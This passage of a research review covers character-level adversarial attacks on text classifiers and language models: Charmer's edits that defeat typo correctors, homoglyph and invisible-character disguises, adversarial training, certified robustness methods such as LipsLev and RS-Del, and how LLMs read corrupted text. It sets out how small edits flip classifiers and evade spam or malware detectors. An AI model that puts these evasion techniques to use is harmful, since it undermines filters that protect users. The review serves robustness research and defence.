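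This criticism is less fair to the robust encodings as research. *Robust Encodings* made a narrow but true guarantee and stated exactly which edits it covered. Charmer barely succeeded under similar restrictions.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the word-recognition network and a BERT model for the robust encodings, but they report no version of either trained to handle the wider edits, which involve spaces, digits or altered first letters. A retrained corrector might recover some of the lost accuracy, but their results don't show how much.

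Retraining alone probably couldn't solve the problem. The word-recognition network would still return separate words for "ch" and "rming" unless someone redesigned it to join strings. For the robust encodings, allowing changes to the first and last letters would link many more words, since "cat" could then become "bat". The larger clusters would further lower accuracy on unaltered text. Deleting odd symbols wouldn't be enough either, because it would turn "for$ce" back into "force" but "%harming" into "harming" rather than "charming".

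The conclusion also depends on whether the freer edits leave the correct answer unchanged, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked only with USE similarity. Against the word-recognition corrector, similarity was 0.90 without the rules restricting edits and 0.85 with them, mostly because the freer attack needed fewer edits. The only human evidence covers the restricted edits. Pruthi and colleagues found that human judgments matched the original sentiment for 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unchanged ones.

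In the six printed examples of attacks on the two defences, a reader could probably still tell whether the review was positive. "Asto nding" and "desp rate" look careless but are easy to understand. "No an" for the name "nolan" is confusing, but it doesn't affect the verdict on the film. So changed meanings probably don't explain success rates of 98% or 100%.

### Unicode normalization and look-alike characters

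Homoglyphs and invisible characters require a different kind of correction, because a reader sees no misspelling. Software can remove some of them with fixed rules instead of a trained model.

Unicode normalization converts different codings of the same text to one standard form. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* gives the example of "é", which a computer can store as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same but count as different strings until a form of normalization called NFC makes them identical. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the full-width "ａ" used in East Asian typesetting with the plain letter. Neither form changes a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters even though they look alike.

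For look-alike characters, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a comparison based on a file called confusables.txt. The file maps each character it lists to a standard look-alike. Software uses these mappings to convert two strings into "skeletons", and if the skeletons match, a person could confuse the strings. The file covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A website can use the comparison to stop someone from registering "аdmin" with a Cyrillic first letter.

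The table shows what each method does to some common disguises.

| Disguise | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| "é" stored as two characters | matches "é" | matches "é" | matches "é" |
| Full-width "ａ" | stays | becomes "a" | becomes "a" |
| Cyrillic "а" | stays | stays | becomes Latin "a" |
| Zero in "fo0lish" | stays | stays | becomes capital "O" |
| Zero-width space | stays | stays | disappears |
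| Backspace character | stays | stays | stays |
| Ordinary space in "ch rming" | stays | stays | stays |

Skeletons catch the most, but they make poor input for a language model. paultendo stresses that the file is for detecting look-alikes, not for normalizing text. It maps "m" to its look-alike "rn", so the skeleton of "film" is "filrn". The file and NFKC also map 31 characters differently. The old long "ſ" becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in a skeleton, so a program that uses both methods can get different results depending on which it applies first.

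A developer could train a classifier on skeletons, much as BERT was trained on the robust encodings. Every homoglyph in the file would then be harmless, since it would have the same skeleton as the letter it imitates. The classifier would have to learn spellings such as "filrn" and could no longer distinguish some characters, such as "1" and "l". Homoglyphs missing from the file would still get through. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo names the file's coverage as a weakness.

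These conversions can also damage legitimate text. All three letters of the Russian word "сор" ("litter") have Latin look-alikes, so a skeleton turns it into "cop". Most Russian words would become a mixture of two alphabets. Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep certain letters from joining, and some emoji consist of several symbols joined by another invisible character. Deleting all invisible characters would break both. Even NFKC can change meaning by turning "10²" into "102".

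A more careful filter would look for words that mix alphabets. A Cyrillic "а" among the Latin letters of "charming" is suspicious, while a word written entirely in Cyrillic is probably Russian. The filter would leave most multilingual text alone, but it would miss an English word made only of Cyrillic look-alikes. It would also flag some brand names and technical terms that mix alphabets legitimately. None of this filtering would have stopped Charmer on SST-2, where it succeeded with ordinary spaces, letters and punctuation.

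### Language models as correctors

A large language model can join "ch" and "rming" and use the rest of the sentence to work out the intended word, which the older correctors couldn't do. Several recent methods therefore have the model correct its own input. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), for example, first creates damaged questions and uses them to write a prompt that teaches the model to correct such errors. It then uses the corrected question to write a second prompt that guides the model's answer.

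A similar technique, self-denoising, asks the model to correct a text before acting on it. *CREME* (2025) uses it as a baseline for models that write code, where a typical error in the instruction is "chack" for "check". *CREME* argues that self-denoising improves the prompt but leaves the model as fragile as before, and that users can't be expected to refine their prompts. The second objection is weaker if the company that runs the model adds the correction step automatically.

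A more general problem is the amount of computation required. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) says that self-denoising can improve accuracy but takes a lot of computation, and that researchers have mostly applied it to classification. For a spam filter, running a large model on every message could take far more computation than the classifier it protects.

A capable model may also correct too much. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that grammar correctors may change what a sentence means. Korean writing combines several letters, called jamo, into each syllable block, so one wrong key can turn a block into a different syllable. Correctors designed for errors in a row of separate letters don't account for this.

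The Korean study tests five kinds of keyboard error on a broad set of exam questions. It finds a signal in the models' internal activity that indicates when a question contains typos, and uses it to decide which questions need special handling. The paper reports that this recovers much of the accuracy lost to typos when models reason step by step, while reducing the computation used on clean questions. Leaving clean questions alone also avoids rewriting correct text.

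Keyboard errors are a much easier test than Charmer, which searched for edits that the corrector would misread. A language model could make the same kind of mistake by restoring "%harming" as "harming", and an attacker with access to the classifier's scores would see that the edit had worked. To find out whether language models are better correctors under attack, researchers would have to run such a search against the corrector and classifier together, allowing changes to spaces and first letters, and ask people whether the correct labels still fit the altered texts. Each of Charmer's roughly 2,000 queries per review would then also require the large model to rewrite the text, so both the test and a real attack would take a lot of computation.

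## Training models to resist edits and proving that they do

Unlike a typo corrector, adversarial training changes the classifier itself, by attacking it during training and teaching it to classify the altered texts correctly. After breaking both spelling defences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues called adversarial training the more promising approach.

### Training on the worst edit

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the model's loss small on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most damaging permitted edit:

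min over θ of Σᵢ [max over S′ of L(f_θ(S′), yᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the correct class for training text Sᵢ, and S′ can be any text within Levenshtein distance k of Sᵢ. Finding the exact maximum for every text would take too long, so training alternates between two steps. An attack searches for a damaging edit to each text in a batch, then the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered texts. The attack has to search again for every batch because changing the weights changes which edits are damaging.

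Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It splits the goal into two terms:

min over θ of Σᵢ [L(f_θ(Sᵢ), yᵢ) + β × max over S′ of D(f_θ(Sᵢ), f_θ(S′))]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged text. In the second, D measures how far an edit shifts the model's probabilities, and β sets how much that shift counts. A larger β favours stable answers over correct ones. The second term applies even if the edit changes the meaning, so if an attack replaces "charming" with "dark", TRADES trains the model to ignore the difference.

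### Typos and substitutions in training

The experiment used BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, and the film reviews of SST-2. In one set of runs, the researchers used Charmer to find the altered texts, with one edit allowed in each. In the other, they used TextGrad, the gradient-based attack that replaces words. Each set had five runs from different random starts, and each run went through the training data once. The researchers then attacked the finished models with Charmer, again limited to one edit, and with TextFooler, which could replace any number of words. All figures in the table are percentages.

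| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, Charmer (one edit) | ASR, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 ± 1.34 | 20.34 ± 1.17 | 95.17 ± 1.15 |
| With TextGrad | 80.94 ± 0.60 | 67.34 ± 4.87 | 71.36 ± 3.63 |

Training with Charmer cut the success rate of one-edit attacks by more than two thirds. The resulting model made more mistakes than the standard one on unchanged reviews, but under attack it classified about 69% of all reviews correctly, compared with about 33% for the standard model.

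The standard model's results match those of the published BERT model that Charmer attacked in the main comparison, so the researchers probably didn't retrain it under the same conditions. Some of the loss in clean accuracy might therefore come from other differences in training.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training with TextGrad makes BERT more vulnerable to character edits. The attack success rate rose by only 3.32 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs, so this result alone is weak evidence. Their measurements during training give the conclusion some support. With TextGrad, both clean accuracy and accuracy under character attack rose for about the first 400 steps and then fell, while with Charmer both kept rising.

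Neither kind of training protected BERT against the other kind of attack. One likely reason is that Charmer misspells words, while TextFooler mostly replaces them with ordinary words that BERT has already learned. Training with Charmer can teach BERT to recognize the fragments of misspelled words or to rely more on the rest of the sentence. But training on a positive review that contains "%harming" doesn't teach BERT how to classify one that contains a correctly spelled "baffling".

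The two tests also differ in strength. Charmer could change only one character, while TextFooler changed about 17 characters per review when it attacked the standard model. Training with Charmer may have forced TextFooler to replace more words before succeeding. The success rate wouldn't reflect this, and the researchers don't report how many words TextFooler replaced in this test.

Since TextGrad's substitutions often change the meaning, TRADES may also train BERT to ignore words that determine the right answer. This could explain both the large loss of clean accuracy and the lack of protection against typos, though no experiment has separated these causes.

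The results cover one small model, one set of short English reviews and one edit per text. A model that resists most single edits may still fail when a text contains ten. The researchers also don't report training a model on both attacks at once, so it is unknown whether BERT could learn to resist both, or how much accuracy on unedited text it would lose by doing so.

### Text encoders for image models

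Some of the same researchers later applied adversarial training to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for captions. Each encoder produces a vector, and CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so a misspelling that shifts the vector can also change the picture.

Other researchers had already trained CLIP's image encoder to resist small changes in pixels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted that method to text, using their fast LEAF attack to find the edits. The goal is

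min over θ of Σᵢ [max over S′ of ‖f_CLIP(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′)‖²]

The researchers keep the original encoder, f_CLIP, fixed and train a copy, f_θ, to give a misspelled caption nearly the same vector that f_CLIP gives the correctly spelled version. This training requires no class labels. Because the vectors for correct captions hardly change, a developer can put the new encoder into an image generator without retraining the rest of the generator.

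The researchers trained encoders of four sizes on 80,000 captions, with one edit per caption. They then tested the encoders on sorting AG-News items by topic, a task the encoders had not been specifically trained to do. Training with LEAF raised the smallest encoder's accuracy under Charmer's one-edit attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. The trained encoder also had the highest accuracy of the models compared at every limit from one to five edits, so training on single edits also helped against multiple edits.

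The attack used in training didn't need to be strong to improve robustness. Random edits alone raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, about half of the 18.7 points gained when LEAF searched 50 positions and 50 characters. In a shorter test on a smaller version of CLIP, accuracy under attack was 59.80% after training with LEAF, compared with 60.17% after training with the much slower Charmer.

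Edits that changed the meaning did more harm. When the researchers allowed any edit during training, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. They avoided most of this loss by forbidding edits that create a new English word, a rule Chanakya and colleagues had proposed in 2024. Without this rule, an edit can turn "cat" into "car", and training then pulls the vector for "car" towards the one for "cat". This result makes it more plausible that changes of meaning also made BERT less accurate when it was trained with TextGrad.

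When a search text contained two edits, the new encoders' recall of matching items was about ten percentage points higher on average than that of ordinary CLIP encoders. With the new encoders, Stable Diffusion also produced better images from misspelled prompts. These results all come from tests against particular attacks, and a different attack might find edits that still work.

### Testing every possible edit

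The simplest way to prove that a model is 1-robust at a text is to test every text one edit away. An average SST-2 review requires about 12,000 queries. At the speed Charmer reached on BERT, that would take roughly eight seconds per review and less than two hours for the whole test set.

Testing every combination of two edits to one review requires up to about 140 million queries, because each of the 12,000 altered texts has about 12,000 possible edits. At the same speed, this would take about a day. Testing each pair of edits in only one order would save about half the time, but adding a third edit would multiply the number of queries by thousands. The proof also covers only the characters tested, so a model could pass and still fail on a homoglyph from another alphabet.

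Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, ran this exhaustive test on small character-level classifiers and compared it with Charmer. In each of twelve combinations of dataset and model version, the accuracy Charmer measured with one edit was at most 0.17 percentage points above the exact figure, so Charmer had found an adversarial example for nearly every text that had one. This makes its one-edit results on BERT more credible, though BERT is a very different kind of model.

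### Limiting the effect of each edit

To prove that a model resists a larger number of edits, a method must cover many texts without testing each one. LipsLev, introduced in a 2025 paper, does this by calculating the most that any single edit can change the model's scores.

Let the margin g be the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one. Suppose that no single edit can change the margin by more than G. Then k edits can't change it by more than k × G, and the answer stays the same as long as the margin is larger than that. The model is therefore k-robust at the text for every k up to

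k* = ⌊g / G⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With several wrong classes, LipsLev calculates k* for each and takes the smallest value, called the certified radius. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the certified radius is 2. Mathematicians call a bound such as G a Lipschitz constant.

G is hard to calculate because Levenshtein distance compares characters, but inside a network the text is a sequence of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore measured changes there with the ERP distance, which Lei Chen and Raymond Ng introduced in 2004. It works like Levenshtein distance, except that inserting or deleting a vector adds the vector's length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of the difference between them. They use this distance in their proof to trace a change through the network.

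1. Each character selects a vector from a table. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one vector, so it costs at most M(E), which is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer combines each group of q neighbouring vectors, using a separate weight matrix for each place in the group. A changed vector passes through all q matrices, so the layer multiplies the change by at most M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖.
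3. The network sets negative values to zero and adds up the results for all positions. Neither operation can enlarge the change.
4. The last layer turns the sum into class scores. It multiplies the effect on the margin by at most ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖, the distance between the weights of the two classes.

Multiplying these limits gives G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ × M(K) × M(E), with another factor M(K) for each further convolutional layer. One ordinary pass through the network gives the margin, and dividing it by G gives the radius.

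An ordinary classifier's G is far too large for this to work. On SST-2, normally trained networks had 86% to 89% clean accuracy, but their G ranged from about 129 to 2,850, and LipsLev couldn't prove robustness for any review. The researchers therefore trained networks with each layer's output divided by that layer's limit, which keeps G at 1 or below. Clean accuracy on SST-2 fell to between 63% and 67%.

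They also tried penalizing a large G. A weak penalty left the networks accurate but almost impossible to verify, while a strong one could produce a classifier that gave nearly every review the same label. One such network had 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% verified accuracy, which is the share of texts it classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every permitted edit. A model that always outputs "positive" is perfectly robust, so a certificate means little without the model's clean accuracy.

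The table shows the main results, in percent. For each dataset, it reports the model version for which LipsLev proved the most robustness to one edit. Fake-News, a set of long articles, has results for only 50 texts because the exhaustive test took more than 15 minutes per article.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: exact robust accuracy | One edit: proved by LipsLev | Two edits: accuracy under Charmer | Two edits: proved by LipsLev |
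|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

By exact count, 45.22% of the SST-2 reviews were safe from any single edit, but LipsLev could prove this for only 18.69%. It assumes that every edit does the maximum possible damage in every layer, which few edits do. For two edits, the true robust accuracy lies between what LipsLev proved and what Charmer measured, and on IMDB that range is more than 50 points wide.

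LipsLev's main benefit is speed: the reported times make it about 900 to 140,000 times faster than the exhaustive test, although the paper claims four to seven orders of magnitude. It can also handle two or more edits, where the exhaustive test ran out of time. A third method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each value inside the network. It proved robustness in more cases than LipsLev on SST-2 and IMDB, but it first had to process every text that a single edit could produce. It therefore took longer than the exhaustive test and gave a less exact answer.

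Longer texts were easier to verify. On SST-2, the reviews that LipsLev verified averaged 127 characters, and the others averaged 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one edit changes the meaning of a long text less. The network's structure probably contributes too. It adds up evidence from every position, so a long text can build up a large margin, while the possible effect of one edit stays the same.

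LipsLev covers convolutional networks that take single characters as input, and its experiments used networks with only one convolutional layer. It doesn't cover BERT or other Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. One obstacle is the tokenizer, because a single edit can replace one token with several, and no limit comparable to M(E) is known for the resulting change. Another is that a standard Transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Removing the tokenizer would solve only the first problem, and Transformers have performed poorly on long texts given as single characters.

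### Deleting characters at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of an input and deletes each element of each copy with the same probability, p. An element can be a character, a byte or a larger unit. A classifier labels all the shortened copies, and the most common label becomes the final answer. The method doesn't calculate anything about the inside of the network.

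The proof relies on the chance that the random deletions remove every trace of the attack. Suppose an attacker replaces r characters. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r of them, and the shortened copy could then equally well have come from the original text. Let μ be the share of copies of the original that receive the winning label. At worst, the altered text loses that label in all the other cases, so its share is at least

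μ − (1 − pʳ)

Insertions and deletions need a slightly different calculation because they change the length of the text. Huang and colleagues handle all three kinds of edit by using the longest common subsequence to compare the two texts. This is the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both. Replacements are the worst case, so the formula covers any mixture of edits.

The answer can't change while the winning label keeps at least half of the copies. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

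r* = ⌊log(3/2 − μ) / log p⌋

For example, if p is 0.9 and 95% of the copies receive the same label, the radius is 5. The label's guaranteed share is at least 54% after five edits but only 48% after six. The formula doesn't depend on alphabet size, so it covers homoglyphs as well as ordinary letters.

Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a long input, because the number of possible deletions doubles with each element. Huang and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of copies and use a cautious lower limit in the formula. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability, unlike a LipsLev certificate, which is certain. If the sample result isn't clear enough, the method returns no answer.

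The researchers tested the method on malware detection, where an attacker edits the bytes of a program to hide it from a detector called MalConv. They trained the detector on shortened files because an ordinary classifier usually performs poorly on them. The table shows results for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs.

| Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
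| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector correctly classified 91% of the files with a guarantee that no 128 edits would change the result. This took on the order of 1,000 queries per file, while testing every possible combination of edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸. The method worked less well on a second collection, VTFeed, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

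The researchers also ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. Four of them succeeded less often against the new detector than against the ordinary one, even though most of the six made far more edits than the certificates cover.

### From program files to sentences

Short texts are much harder to protect this way. Even if every shortened copy receives the same label, the formula requires a deletion rate of at least 50% to guarantee that one edit won't change the label, and about 71% for two edits. A large program can still have enough bytes left to identify it, but a short review can become hard to read. With half its characters deleted, "it 's a charming and often affecting journey ." might become "i'chrin ad otn fecg jrn".

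*CERT-ED* (2024) applies random deletion to text classification with any number of classes, but deletes tokens instead of characters. The remaining words stay readable, which makes the classifier's task easier. But the certificate counts token edits, and one character edit can amount to several of them. For example, changing "charming" to "%harming" turns one word into at least two tokens, so a guarantee against one token edit may not cover it.

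A guarantee against token edits also covers replacements that should change the answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of changing "He likes cat" to "He hates cat".

Inputs of different lengths also need different deletion rates. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte program leaves about 1,250 bytes, but the same rate leaves less than one character of an average SST-2 review. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore lets the rate vary with the input, for example with its length, and extends the proof to cases where an attacker's edits also change the rate.

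## How large language models read corrupted text

Large language models can often make sense of badly damaged text, even without being trained to resist edits in the ways just described. Most of the evidence for this comes from text damaged at random or by a fixed rule. An attacker who searches for the most harmful edit is harder to resist, as Charmer's success against Llama 2 and Vicuna showed.

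### An invisible character after every letter

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to discourage students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. It inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. The question looks normal on screen, but anyone who copies it also copies the extra characters. The researchers used Unicode's 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding symbol. With one insertion per character, the word "the" reaches the model as six tokens, because a selector follows each of its three letters.

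These insertions change a 200-character question by 200 edits in Levenshtein distance, while Charmer usually needed fewer than five. But the insertions come at regular intervals, and the researchers didn't choose any of them to mislead a particular model.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K mathematics problems each model solved. "Thinking" means the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

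| Model | No insertions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

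Accuracy on clean text differs by no more than three percentage points across the seven rows, but with one insertion per character it ranges from 10.0% to 88.5%. Accuracy on clean text therefore poorly predicts accuracy on corrupted text. Larger models did better within each family, but Llama 3.1-70B did far worse than Qwen3-30B, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Thinking helped when the model could still read part of the text, but with three insertions it made no difference to Qwen3-30B's accuracy.

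Results were similar on programming problems. On 100 problems from Luogu, a Chinese site for programming contests, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 52.6 with one insertion and to 40.8 with three. Qwen3-30B in thinking mode fell from 53.2 to 17.2 and 0.8, respectively. As a way to prevent cheating, the method works well only against some models, and a student could defeat it with a short program that deletes the selectors.

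### Broken tokens and added noise

The insertions do damage by forcing the tokenizer to split every word into single letters and by filling the text with meaningless tokens. Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect of the splitting separately by giving the models clean problems with one token per character.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
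| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

Only the small models lost much when words were split into single letters. Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 percentage points from the splitting and another 48.0 when an invisible character followed each letter. Llama 3.1-70B lost 5.3 points and then another 78.3. The invisible characters therefore account for about 95% of the total loss in both cases, although the two effects may not be additive, since split words may be harder to reassemble when other tokens separate the letters.

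Splitting a word does little harm only if each letter keeps its own token. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital "A" after each character instead of an invisible character, Qwen3-30B solved 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. With one insertion, "cat" becomes "cAaAtA", and a tokenizer may join an "A" to the "t" after it. The model then receives a token for "At" and none for "t". The invisible character, a variation selector, doesn't merge with letters. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, one "A" no longer did more harm than two, which supports their explanation.

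Inserting a variety of selectors did more harm than repeating one. In a test that seems to have used three insertions per character, Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every insertion was the same selector, but about 2% when the researchers drew from all 256. Repeating a single asterisk was about as harmful as using all 256 selectors, possibly because an asterisk already has meanings, including multiplication, while a rare selector has almost none.

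Irregular spacing also made the text harder to read when there was an average of about one selector per character, but not when there were two. Without thinking, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems with exactly one selector per character and 25.8% when the number varied between zero and two. At an average of two, it solved 4.7% with a fixed number and 5.5% with a varying one.

The insertions lowered accuracy more on long questions than on short ones. Zhuo and colleagues put uninformative introductions of different lengths before the problems. The longest introduction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy on clean text by less than one percentage point. With one selector per character, the same introduction lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% without thinking and from 57.5% to 22.3% with thinking. The insertions also did less harm when the problems were translated into Chinese. The researchers suggest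 this is because each Chinese character carries more information than an English letter. A Chinese problem also has fewer characters, so it receives fewer insertions.

### Writing out a clean copy

A person might solve such a problem by copying out the text without the noise and working from the copy. To check whether models do the same, Zhuo and colleagues sorted the answers Qwen3-30B gave, with thinking turned off, to problems with one selector per character. They used the same model to help sort them.

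| What the answer contains | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy of the problem | 22.4% | 93% |
| A clean copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean copy | 32.7% | 33% |

The paper reports that 49.6% of answers with a clean copy were right, compared with 33% of answers without one. The whole advantage came from accurate copies, and answers with a faulty copy were right slightly less often than answers with no copy.

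Answers with an accurate copy may also come from problems that were easier to read, so changing the prompt gives better evidence that copying helps. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters first raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1-70B had written a clean copy in only 5% of its answers. After seeing an example it always wrote one, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.8%. Much of Llama's low accuracy in the main test therefore came from not attempting a repair it could often make. With three selectors per character, the example helped little, raising Qwen3-30B to 8.5% and leaving Llama at about 1%.

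Qwen3-30B wrote "the" as a single token, even when the worked example split its own words into letters. Zhuo and colleagues had expected the model to find the pattern, skip every second token and copy the rest one letter at a time. They conclude that the model probably recovers the meaning before it writes anything, because the network gives more and more weight to the real characters as the text passes through its layers. They call this implicit denoising.

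Some measurements fit the idea. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In Qwen3-14B, some heads drew mostly on the real characters even when three selectors followed each one. In Qwen3-30B, the internal vectors for clean and noisy versions of a problem had a similarity above 0.6 in most layers. The similarity fell as the noisy text grew longer, whereas a fixed rule for skipping noise should work as well at the end of a text as at the start.

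This evidence suggests the mechanism but doesn't establish it. Training makes models write common words as single tokens, so the output doesn't reveal how the model recovered them. A skipping rule could also become less reliable in a long text if the model's tracking of its position gradually got worse. Researchers could test the hypothesis by switching off the heads that draw on real characters and checking whether accuracy collapses on noisy text but not on clean text. Zhuo and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and they describe the mechanism as a hypothesis.

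### How training teaches models about spelling

Tokenizers normally split a given text in only one way, so it isn't obvious why a model should understand any other split. If "probable" is always one token in training, the model isn't directly taught to treat "prob" followed by "able" as the same word. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied how models develop this ability. They replaced the standard tokens of a prompt with other tokens from the same vocabulary that spell exactly the same text. This change, which they call retokenization, can't alter the meaning as a typo can.

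One study used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers also published versions saved during training. For prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it compared the model's vector at the last token of the standard prompt with the vector when the same text was split into different tokens. The differences shrank during training in every layer examined except the last, where they grew. Prompts with typos showed the same pattern. Ordinary training therefore brings the vectors for different spellings and tokenizations of a text closer together inside the network, without making them identical.

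The remaining differences affect the answers. Jain and colleagues ran up to 151 versions of each prompt, and the model failed more often on the retokenized versions than on the standard ones. Success on both kinds rose together during training and jumped sharply when the developers fine-tuned the model on example instructions and answers. But the model also solved some problems it had failed in standard form when the text was split differently.

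Prompts with typos succeeded more often than retokenized prompts, which is surprising because typos damage the text itself. But the researchers put typos only in the plain-language description of each task, while retokenization seems to have affected the program code too, so the comparison doesn't show that typos do less harm than splitting the same words into unusual tokens.

Jain and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Zhipeng Yang and others, who argue that attention in the early layers makes models robust to single-character tokens. In their account, attention passes information between the letters of a word until the network has rebuilt the word. This would explain why splitting clean text into single letters harms large models' performance so little, and why noise is more harmful, since the network must first identify which tokens belong to the word.

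*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of typos layer by layer in four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. In the smallest GPT-2, replacing 5% of characters with neighbouring keys raised the average loss per token from 3.92 to 5.91, or perplexity from about 50 to 370. Replacing 5% of tokens at random raised perplexity only to about 120. The two rates aren't equivalent, because if each letter has a 5% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one typo.

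Typos and random character changes also made the internal vectors less similar to those for clean text than any other kind of damage did. The low similarity is partly due to shifted tokens. A typo can turn one token into three and shift every token after it, so the comparison pairs vectors for different words.

Chan and colleagues also searched for the attention heads responsible for recovery. They restored the clean output of one head at a time and measured how much of the damage disappeared. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to had the strongest association with recovery, with a correlation of 0.74 after random token replacement. The method needs clean and damaged texts whose tokens line up, so the researchers couldn't apply it to typos or use it to identify which heads repair a misspelled word.

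### Typing errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates the mistakes people make when typing. It uses the keyboard layout of each language to replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, add an extra letter, leave one out, or swap two letters typed with different hands. It makes errors more often in long words and in the later letters of a word, and it leaves numbers unchanged so that a typo can't change the answer to a mathematics problem.

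At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo to be natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 with random errors. MulTypo did significantly better in all twelve languages except Arabic.

Models also performed better on the natural errors. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. The middle column shows results with errors and other replacements from Wikipedia's edit history.

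| Words altered | Random errors | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even when nobody chose the errors to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains similar typing errors. The Wikipedia edits include some words with a different meaning, which may explain part of their effect.

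The main experiment used 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Errors had little effect on how well the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, but they did more harm in mathematics, where the average accuracy of the Qwen models fell from about 40% to 27% with errors in 70% of words. Accuracy also fell on 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though small differences there are uncertain because each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

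Larger models weren't always more robust. With errors in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest OLMo model lost 9.5% and the largest lost 4.3%. But the Qwen models, from smallest to largest, lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%.

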